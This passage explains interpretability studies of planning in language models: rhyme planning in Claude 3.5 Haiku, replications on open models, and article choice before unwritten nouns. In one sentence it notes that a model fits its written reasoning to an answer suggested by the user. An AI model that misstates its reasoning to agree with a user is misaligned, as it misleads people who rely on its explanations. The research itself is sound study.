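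The words up to "starving" were the same in every run, so these results are evidence only about forward planning. They show that features at the newline influence the seventh word of the next line. General disruption is not a good explanation, because it could lower the probability of "rabbit" but would be unlikely to produce "habit", "green" or "chimpanzee" depending on which features the researchers changed.

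### Steering at other positions

Lindsey and colleagues also repeated this intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosting the "green" feature. The probability of "green" as the last word rose only when they steered at the newline. If the "green" feature just promoted the word "green" wherever they added it, steering at a later token such as "starving" should have worked too.

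The test is weaker evidence that the model holds the plan only at the newline. The planning features were active only there, so suppressing them at other tokens removed nothing, and the test would have missed a plan stored in some other form at a later token. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions. If the couplet test did the same, each later token attended to the newline exactly as before, and "green" had little chance of reaching the output from a position that normally gets almost no attention from those tokens.

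### The word "like"

To find out whether the planned word also affects the middle of the line, the researchers traced a graph for "like", the fourth word. The same "rabbit" features at the newline contributed to "like" by promoting a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

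This is the most direct evidence of backward planning in the experiment. Changing the features for the last word made the model switch from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads up to a habit. The words before the rhyme changed with the goal, whereas the "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" would be the same for any city. Lindsey and colleagues report one other case of working backwards, in which the model fits its written reasoning to an answer suggested by the user.

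### Rewriting the whole line

The researchers then repeated the interventions at the newline and let the model write the entire second line, with 500 samples per experiment. The table compares the endings with those from the tests that kept that line fixed up to "starving".

| Change at the newline | Line kept up to "starving" | Whole line rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
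| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

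Suppressing "rabbit" almost eliminated it as an ending, which again supports forward planning. The share of lines ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it" rose. Anthropic describes the model as moving to "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed, which is true of continuations from "His hunger was" but not of freely written lines.

About a third of the ordinary lines ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". These endings remained common whether the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" or the "habit" features, so those features don't explain them. The model may have planned these endings with other features or improvised them.

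One of the sample lines with "rabbit" suppressed reads "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The word still appears as the subject but no longer ends the line, which fits the idea that these features act as a plan for the last word.

The rewritten lines also provide some evidence of backward planning. When the line had to begin "His hunger was like a starving", injecting "green" led to endings in "green" in roughly 41% of cases, the sum of the three listed. When the model could write its own line, the share was 73%, even with the feature injected at a third of the strength. "Like a starving" is a poor way to lead up to "green", and when the model was free to choose, it wrote lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The comparison isn't clean, because the injection strength also differed between the two cases.

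### What the 70% counts

To test more than the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once per poem.

This figure counts endings, so it measures forward planning. A line can end in the right word without the earlier words leading up to it, and the sample lines published as successes differ a lot in this respect. One poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," and with "rabbit" injected the model continued "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." Stories don't usually make pages hop, so the planned word very probably influenced the choice of "hop" and "bounce."

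Another poem began "There once was a bot named Claude," and with "green" injected the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green." Nothing in this line leads up to "green", and "kind" would have fitted better. With "rabbit" injected instead, the model wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", which partly prepares for the word. An animal fits naturally after "like a", but chatting has no clear connection to rabbits.

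One line in the "rabbit" column ends in "hare" instead. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." If the 70% includes this line, the scoring accepted close synonyms. The line is one of the better examples of preparation, since "soft" and "timid" suit either animal.

None of these lines rhymes with the one before it, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme that normally helps determine the planned word.

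A different way to count, one that would measure preparation, is to remove the last word from each rewritten line and check whether the unsteered model is more likely to supply the injected word there than after the original line. The model would presumably be likely to supply "rabbit" after "Hop and bounce like a", but unlikely to supply "green" after "helpful and".

The 70% figure also doesn't show whether the model had a plan of its own in the 25 poems. The injected features show that a planned word represented at the newline can lead the model to end the line with that word, but not that the model normally represents one there.

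### When no planned word appears

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the transcoder had no feature for the planned word in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

A transcoder learns a fixed number of features, and whatever they fail to capture ends up in error terms that researchers can't interpret or trace back to their causes. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder. Suppose a poem's second line ends in "marmalade" and the graph has no marmalade feature at the newline. The model may have improvised the word, or it may have planned it in a part of the activations that the transcoder doesn't reproduce, and the graph could look the same in both cases. Transcoders are less likely to learn features for obscure concepts,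 so researchers are more likely to miss plans for unusual words.

The real share of these poems with a plan could therefore be anywhere from about half to all. Even the lower figure assumes that the features influenced the text in every poem where they appeared, which the paper shows in detail only for the carrot couplet. Activation patching doesn't depend on features, so it could reveal a plan that the transcoder missed. It would do so if copying the newline activation from one poem into another changed the second poem's ending to suit the first.

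### From the replacement model to Claude

The graphs describe the replacement model, which may produce the same output as Claude through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a prompt about capital cities. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so the chain disappeared. The path from the rhyme to "rabbit" may likewise have more stages in Claude than in the graph.

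The interventions are better evidence because they take place in the original model, but the way the researchers apply them guarantees some of their effects on other features. In the layers where the researchers hold activations at the changed values, the direct effects of one feature on another always agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's outputs. In the couplet experiment, the words Claude wrote are stronger evidence than the graph.

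The experiment also does not explain why the model writes "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, even though the "rabbit" features are available to every token of that line. The graph for "like" includes features for approaching the end of a rhyming line, which may be part of the explanation, but the graphs do not explain the model's attention patterns.

The interventions were also strong. The researchers set suppressed features to minus 10 or minus 15 times their normal activation, and injected "green" at 5 to 15 times its maximum. The model is unlikely to reach such states in ordinary use. It still wrote mostly fluent lines, although one oddly gives the character who wants the carrot a beak. The size of these effects doesn't measure how much a plan influences the text without intervention.

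Lindsey and colleagues claim only that planning appears to occur in the examples they show. Researchers outside Anthropic can't easily check even these, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations are not public. They have run rhyme tests on open models instead, with conflicting results. Maar and colleagues describe circuits that parallel those in Haiku, while Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, find that of the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme information at the line break.

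## The rhyme test on open models and its conflicting results

Three studies from 2026 repeated the couplet test on models whose activations anyone can examine, and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models and called implicit planning a universal mechanism, found even in models with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models choose the rhyme in advance but do little to make the words before it fit. Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models relied on the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to hold its planned word.

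The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. The researchers changed activations at different positions and by different methods, and they set different standards for what counts as backward planning.

### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues worked with rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme with one another, such as "king" and "ring". For each of ten families, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines. They used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series.

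The steering vector was the difference of averages described earlier, here between first lines that end in the target family and those that end in the original one. They computed it separately for each layer and position and added it to a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair of families, they reported the layer and position where steering worked best.

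One test line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B normally continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In nearly every model, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering. The exceptions were the base versions (those not trained to follow instructions) of Gemma3 1B and Llama3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

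### Regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to check whether a steered model prepares for the new rhyme or just swaps the final word. They take the second line of a finished couplet, delete the first line and the final word, and have the model fill in a last word. The model no longer has a word to rhyme with, so it can only use the remaining words of the second line.

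The numbers in this example of the test are invented. A model writes 1,000 second lines to follow first lines that end in "brick", "sick" and similar words. The researchers remove the last word of each second line, so "And stood for years, enduring every trick" becomes "And stood for years, enduring every". The model then completes the shortened lines, and 180 of the 1,000 new last words (18%) rhyme with "brick".

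Some of those words would have turned up by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers count how often the same 1,000 completions fall into each of the other nine families. If 270 do so in total, the average is 30 per family, or 3%. The gap between 18% and 3% means that the lines make the rhyme they were written for more likely.

The researchers then repeat the test on lines the model wrote while they steered it from "brick" towards "rain". If steering only swapped the last word, the model would have written lines such as "enduring every rain", and the shortened versions would yield words that rhyme with "rain" about 3% of the time. If steering also changed the preparation, the rate should be close to 18%.

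In the real experiment, every model's regeneration rate without steering was above chance, and the rates for steered lines were close to the unsteered rate. This is the main evidence that small open models plan backwards as well as forwards.

The poem's topic could explain part of the effect. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds more likely, and that line may well end in "sing" whether or not the model was aiming for a rhyme. The steering experiments partly control for this, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But the steering vector could also carry a topic. Many common words that rhyme with "light" relate to light and darkness, so an average over lines that end in them may push the model towards those subjects as well as the sound. "Bathed in a golden" fits either explanation. Maar and colleagues rebuilt the training lines for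 some families so that 17 different words each ended five lines, which keeps any one word from dominating the average but doesn't remove a theme that the words share.

### Rhyme features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on subjects such as war, friendship and the weather, so that the tested models couldn't complete well-known couplets from memory. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough, as in "craze" and "page".

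They used transcoder features to trace how the models produce a rhyme. In the larger models, the second line begins with little sign of a plan. As the line nears its end, features that mark this stage become active and draw attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound of the rhyme are active. Attention then brings those sound features into the second line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, the features for "-ayed" arrive partway through the next line and eventually lead to "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

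Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for nearing the end of a line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. Some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20% of couplets, although the sample included only couplets these models had previously rhymed.

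To test forward planning, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those from a couplet with another rhyme by 7, then let the model write. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that the best of them normally rhymed only 60% of the time.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines departed from the original wording sooner than lines resampled at random without steering. To find out whether the new wording suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line. Then, while still steering the model, they tested which line made it easier for the model to reach the new rhyme.

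The two lines did equally well. When they gave the model the steered line and stopped steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Given the original line, it almost always used that rhyme, but they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed correctly, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. They conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning, though the results for the larger models lean towards it.

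### Two tests of backward planning

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, including the one with 14 billion parameters, and found that they passed the regeneration test. The conflicting results must therefore come largely from differences in method.

The regeneration test removes the first line and applies no steering, so even a slight lean in the wording can show up in the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering when they compared the two wordings. The first line and the steering each give the model strong information about the rhyme, which could hide a small benefit from the wording. Steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever the line says, and when steering is off, the model can attend to the original rhyme word again.

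The two studies also use different thresholds. To pass the regeneration test, a model only has to beat chance. For the shortened "brick" lines, a rate of 6% against 3% would count as backward planning if the difference were reliable, even though 94% of the lines would not help the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen looked for an advantage large enough to matter while the model was already under pressure to rhyme. Qwen-3 may prepare for its rhymes a little, enough to meet Maar and colleagues' threshold but not Hanna and Ameisen's.

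The steering methods also differ. One uses an average over 85 first lines, which captures anything that distinguishes two rhyme families at that position, including information nobody has identified. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that met their definition of a rhyme feature. Qwen-3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the texts that activate these features most are often fragments of irregularly spelled words. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their definition picks out mostly correct features but misses a fair number. Any features it missed would have kept promoting the old rhyme, which could explain the lower success rate and part of the weak preparation.

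Running the regeneration test on the lines that Hanna and Ameisen steered would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test and how much from the steering.

### What a probe finds at the newline

Ma and Rui asked where the rhyme information is located and whether it moves. They first took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines, and had each model write its own. They then used linear probes to predict the model's rhyme word from the hidden state at one position, such as the newline.

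As a control, they first trained probes on ordinary text, using 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The probes had to predict the token that the model would write some number of steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the probes did far better there.

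The probes at the newline also outperformed probes at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3 this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was clearly above zero only in the largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters respectively.

The control shows that hidden states don't generally reveal a word eight tokens away, but not that the newline holds the word the model is going to write. As in the counting example, the probe may supply the rule. If the newline state merely contains "fright", a probe trained on 1,000 couplets could learn that "night" often follows, whereas ordinary text has no such rule. Ma and Rui recognise that the newline may collect information about the rhyme that no later computation uses.

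A comparison with text that contains the same words but needs no rhyme would be more informative, and Maar and colleagues made a small one. They examined features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network similar to a transcoder, except that it breaks down activations instead of imitating a layer. One feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was active on the newline after the first line but not on the newline after the second, where the poem is over. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on newlines, and steering at the newline doesn't work in that model either.

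### From the rhyme word to the newline

To test whether the models use the information at the newline, Ma and Rui ran activation patching experiments. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Each prompt also included the opening words of the second line, here "and hoped that". While the model continued the "fright" version, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" version. A successful patch produced lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The corrupt rhyme rate is the share of completions that switch to the inserted rhyme. Because the paired words mean nearly the same thing, a change of topic is unlikely to explain the switch.

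Ma and Rui first patched one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, with a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). They call this crossover a handoff. If they change the rhyme word at layer 10, the new rhyme is still copied to the newline. By layer 40 the change comes too late, because the old rhyme is already stored at the newline and the model uses it for the second line.

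In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word stayed effective through the layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect. All layers at a position were also patched at once. The table gives the corrupt rhyme rates for the two largest models in each series.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
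| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each rate is based on 100 completions, but these come from only five pairs of prompts, so the interval around 0.63 is wide. Across the five pairs, the rate at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui checked the pattern with steering vectors on a larger set of prompts and found the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the newline. They again found no handoff in the other two large models.

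The results of Ma and Rui and of Maar and colleagues differ less than their conclusions do. Both studies find that a change at the last word redirects the rhyme in nearly every model, and that a change at the newline does so in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also find the newline effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Maar and colleagues count successful steering at either position as evidence of a plan, so they conclude that planning is universal. Ma and Rui focus on the newline, where the rhyme information has moved away from the word it came from, and conclude that planning sites of this kind are rare.

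Size alone doesn't explain why the handoff is rare. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and shows no handoff, while Gemma2 9B is much smaller and responds to steering at the newline. Ma and Rui leave open which differences in architecture or training are responsible.

### The heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui also looked for the components that bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word. They then replaced the highest-ranked heads' outputs at the newline with those from the run with the other rhyme. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five, all in layers 28 and 30, raised the corrupt rhyme rate to 46%.

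That experiment changes everything the five heads would have copied from the other prompt. For a stricter test, they ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded what the five heads then wrote to the newline. They then reran the original prompt, changing only those heads' outputs at the newline to the recorded ones. Any effect had to travel from the last word through those heads to the newline and on to the second line. The rate was 57%, about 90% of the 63% they had obtained by replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% figure is uncertain because it rests on the same five pairs, and its interval extends past 100%.

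Maar and colleagues studied the next stage in Gemma2 9B, in which information about the rhyme reaches the second line. Two attention heads carry most of this information, and they attend to both the last word of the first line and the newline. One of the example couplets begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continues with "every trick", but steering towards "rain" makes "sun and rain" the more likely continuation. Across four such couplets, copying only the outputs of these two heads from the steered run into the normal one recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

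### A replication at a different position

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the steering experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders. The first version of the paper, from April, reported that the effect of steering on a rhyme was again concentrated at a single token, which illustrates how much the effect depends on position.

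One prompt contained four lines of a poem, with the last word missing. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 unless the feature was injected at the last token of the prompt, which raised it to 0.457.

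In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering worked at the newline, with a whole line still to write. In these two models, Jacopin's intervention works immediately before the output and has no effect at the newline. No words come between that position and the output, so the result can't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition that a planned token lie at least two tokens ahead, and it provides no evidence about backward planning. Jacopin corrected the claim in a July revision, after reviews and further experiments. The replication confirms that steering can depend sharply on position, but not that the rhyme is planned at the line break.

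The method of choosing features also partly explains the result. Jacopin looked for features whose output direction closely matches the vector for a particular word. Such a feature mainly promotes that word as the next token. Injecting such a feature for "around" halfway through the prompt would promote the word there, where the text is already fixed. *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges the same limit, noting that features found this way write a rhyme word and can reveal a plan only if the plan is visible through them.

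Most of the effects were also tiny. Across 136 combinations of prompt and injected word in Gemma 2 2B, the probability of the injected word peaked at the last token in 70% of cases. But in 98 of the 136 it stayed below one in a million, and it reached 10% in only nine.

The corrected result agrees with the other studies. Maar and colleagues found no pronounced newline effect in small models, and Ma and Rui got a rate of 2% when they patched the newline in the smallest Llama model they tested.

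### Planning or looking back

In most of these models, then, the second line takes its rhyme from the last word of the first line, which stays in the text where the model can attend to it at any time. A model that attends to that word only when it needs a last word is improvising, like a person who reads "brick", writes most of the next line without thinking about the rhyme, and then looks back and picks "trick". Changing "brick" to "stone" in the prompt would change this model's ending too, so a changed ending is not evidence of a hidden plan.

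Steering or patching the last word in the lowest layers is nearly the same as making that edit, because the state at "brick" there consists largely of information about the word itself. Some of Ma and Rui's successful patches replaced the state for "dark" with the state for "night" in layers 0 to 2. Success in these layers shows that the model follows the rhyme scheme, but not whether it works out anything about the second line before writing it.

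Looking back at earlier text can still be part of planning. If a model retrieves the rhyme halfway through the line and uses it to choose the words that follow, it is representing a property of the last word in advance and using that to guide the words leading up to it. The rhyme comes from visible text, but the plan the model forms from it is internal. It therefore matters more when the rhyme begins to affect the wording than where it comes from.

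The available evidence mostly suggests that open models prepare the rhyme late in the second line. In Gemma2 9B, the two heads that read the rhyme attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually influence the output only near the end of the second line. The choice between "every trick" and "sun and rain" comes two or three words before the line ends. Hanna and Ameisen report much the same timing in Qwen-3. In a minority of couplets, they also found features for a specific word that were active slightly before the model wrote it, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night".

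Larger models may start planning sooner. In an example from Gemma3 27B, steering from one rhyme to another changed the most likely word after the line's opening "Now" from "it" to "all", though the overall probabilities changed much more at a comma later in the line.

These models also seem to plan a sound more than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B between "night" and "light", which both rhyme with the first line's ending, "tight". The probability of the target word moved by at most 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one, less than when they steered between rhyme families. This result comes from a single prompt, but it suggests that word-level plans, like the one for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, are weaker in these models. Steering between two words that share a rhyme is a better test of planning than steering between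 families, because a model can get the rhyme's sound from the first line but not the choice between "night" and "light".

### When a patch has no effect

The near-zero rates at the newline show that replacing the newline state is not enough to change the rhyme. They don't prove that most models hold no plan there, because the second line may also receive the same information by another route.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses between a rhyme for "fright" and a rhyme for "fear" by comparing two scores, and that the logistic function turns their difference into a probability. The last word of the first line adds 5 to the score of its rhyme, and the newline adds 2. In a normal run, the "fright" rhyme leads by 7 to 0 and is chosen 99.9% of the time. If a researcher patches the newline with the state from the "fear" run, the "fright" rhyme still leads by 5 to 2, so the corrupt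 rhyme rate is only about 5%. If the researcher instead leaves the newline alone and prevents the second line from attending to the first line's last word, the "fright" rhyme leads by 2 to 0 and is chosen 88% of the time. Patching the newline therefore has little effect, even though the newline alone is enough to produce the rhyme most of the time.

Patching the last word in an early layer, by contrast, can alter both routes at once, because the newline comes after the word and can read from it. High rates at the last word and low rates at the newline are therefore partly to be expected whenever information flows from the word to the newline. The results in later layers are better evidence that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B read the rhyme directly from the last word, because by then the newline has had many layers in which to copy the rhyme.

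Experiments show that such parallel routes exist even in Gemma3 27B, the model with the clearest handoff. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both. They presumably did so only for the second line, since the newline itself has to get the rhyme from the last word. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, although its regeneration scores were highest when it had access to both.

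Patching attention heads one at a time can also mislead. When Ma and Rui did this in the same model, no single head had a measurable effect, although five of them together carry most of the rhyme information to the newline. A researcher who tested only single heads might have concluded that attention heads play no part in this transfer.

A patch can also miss a plan because the model hasn't formed it yet. Ma and Rui tested six positions, from the end of the first line to the opening words of the second. A model might retrieve the rhyme only at "enduring", five words into the second line. No patch at the six positions would then find the plan, though a patch at the last word of the first line would change what the model later retrieves.

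The results also depend on how researchers score the output. Jacopin tried to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B with six methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, that did not combine suppressing and injecting features. Success was measured by how often the target word became the model's first choice, and it never did. Yet activation patching strongly reduced the score of the word the model would otherwise have written. Jacopin also applied these methods at the last token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues succeeded with similar vectors at the end of the first line. The failures are therefore not evidence that ordinary steering can't change a rhyme plan, and the July revision limits the claim to the methods tested.

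For Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the attention-blocking experiment would be more informative than another patch. If either model still rhymed when the second line could not attend to the first line's last word, that would show the model can use the rhyme information that probes find at the newline, but that the last word outweighs it in normal runs.

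## Choosing "a" or "an": plans a few words long

Plans are hard to identify in couplets because the rhyme word stays in the text and many different lines can lead to the same ending. Hanna and Ameisen also tried a much smaller task. They gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. It is "an" for "accountant" but "a" for "bookkeeper", which fits the description almost as well.

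The choice of "a" or "an" therefore depends on the first sound of the particular word that follows, and the meaning of the sentence isn't enough to settle it. That word comes two tokens after the prompt, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning allows. Only the article comes in between, and it varies with the goal, unlike the "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin".

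A model can get the article right without a plan. It can write "a" every time, which is usually correct, or it may have learned that mentions of financial records tend to come before "an". To show that it plans, researchers have to find a representation of the noun and change it.

### Which models write "an"

The test set has 108 professions and 350 everyday objects, each with a short description. Of the 458 nouns, 105 need "an". Hanna and Ameisen started each prompt with one complete example, such as "Someone who provides treatment for physical or mental conditions is a therapist", because without it the models often wrote something other than an article.

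Recall is the percentage of sentences needing a given article in which the model wrote that article. Recall of "a" was above 80% for every model, but this means little, since a model that always wrote "a" would score 100%. Recall of "an" depended on model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an", those with 4 and 8 billion scored in between, and the one with 14 billion scored above 80%.

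A second task tests the choice between "is" and "are". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1", while any larger remainder calls for "are". The models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is", while the larger ones always did. The small models could do the subtraction, though. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They either worked out the number only after the verb, or worked it out earlier but didn't use it to choose the verb.

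The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) should continue with "el pulpo". Recall of the feminine article "la" never rose above 60%. The researchers found few features for the planned nouns, and changing them had little effect. These features responded to the English word. A feature for "octopus" can't by itself determine whether the article is "el" or "la", because English nouns have no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish.

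### Changing the "accountant" features

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They activate features that promote the word's opening letters, "acc", and features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for such noun features among those active at the last token. They looked for features that either promote the noun (or its beginning) or respond to it in at least five of the ten texts that activate them most.

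The researchers set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

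The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default and the noun features are needed mainly to override it. This difference also limits the finding, because a model that writes "a doctor" may have followed the default without any plan for "doctor".

Multiplying the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models have a link from noun to article even though they often fail the task. When they wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer noun features active than when they correctly wrote "an". They seem to fail at least partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough before choosing the article.

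These interventions measure the features' effect on the article, which is the evidence for backward planning. Forward planning also requires the features to make the model write the noun. They probably do, since Hanna and Ameisen found that strengthening them in unrelated stories often had that effect. But in the original sentences, changing the article could change the noun by itself, because "bookkeeper" is more likely than "accountant" after "a". A cleaner test would keep "an" in place, zero the features at "is", and check whether "accountant" became less likely.

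### A direct push towards "an"

One objection is that the noun features might raise the probability of "an" without any further processing. If other features promote both articles, and the vector that the "accountant" feature adds to the residual stream happens to point partly towards "an", the model would favour "an" by coincidence.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features at their original values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker. Zeroing the noun features did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

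They also cite the stories, where strengthening the noun features often produced the noun but seldom "a" or "an" before it. That would be surprising if the features promoted the article directly. This evidence is less convincing, because stories also often put other words before the noun, as in "the accountant" or "her accountant".

A small experiment in Chinese gave a more mixed result. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle", and the choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words. In each, they weakened the features for the expected noun and strengthened those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. The effect was about half as large when they held the other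 features fixed, so a good part of it did not pass through those features. They suggest this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

For English, the reply rebuts the claim that a direct push explains the whole effect. This rebuttal may not be necessary, because a representation of "accountant" that made "an" more likely in a single step and then caused the model to write "accountant" would still satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The objection is damaging only if the features' effect on the article is unrelated to the noun that follows.

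### "An accountant" as a single unit

The model might also store "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then be no more of a plan than writing "acc" as the first piece of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also pass the verb task, and that "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single stored unit.

This reply is weaker than the one about direct effects. In the verb task, "is" always comes before the same number, and "there is 1" is a common enough string for a model to have learned it whole. The verb also depends on how many dogs remain, not on how the model words the number. "There is" would also be correct before "only a single dog". A feature for the number 1 could therefore be an intermediate result, like Texas in the question about Dallas, that the model uses once for the verb and again for the number. The choice between "a" and "an" doesn't have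 this problem, because it depends on the word that follows.

Another of their results is better evidence against the single-unit explanation. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". A model that had stored the noun only as part of "an accountant" shouldn't do this. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a direction in activations encoding the first sound of the word after the article causally affects the choice of article, and proposes that the model anticipates that word. This is evidence of a more general rule, since a model doesn't need to memorise the article for each noun if it can choose it by sound.

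### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used questions to test the same choice in all 23 of their models. They formed ten pairs of nouns, each with one that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". They steered in both directions, which gave 20 ordered pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote questions that suggested each noun without naming it, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three small models could answer. They computed each steering vector from 13 questions per noun and tested it on five others. They also used seven neutral questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", for which either noun was a valid answer.

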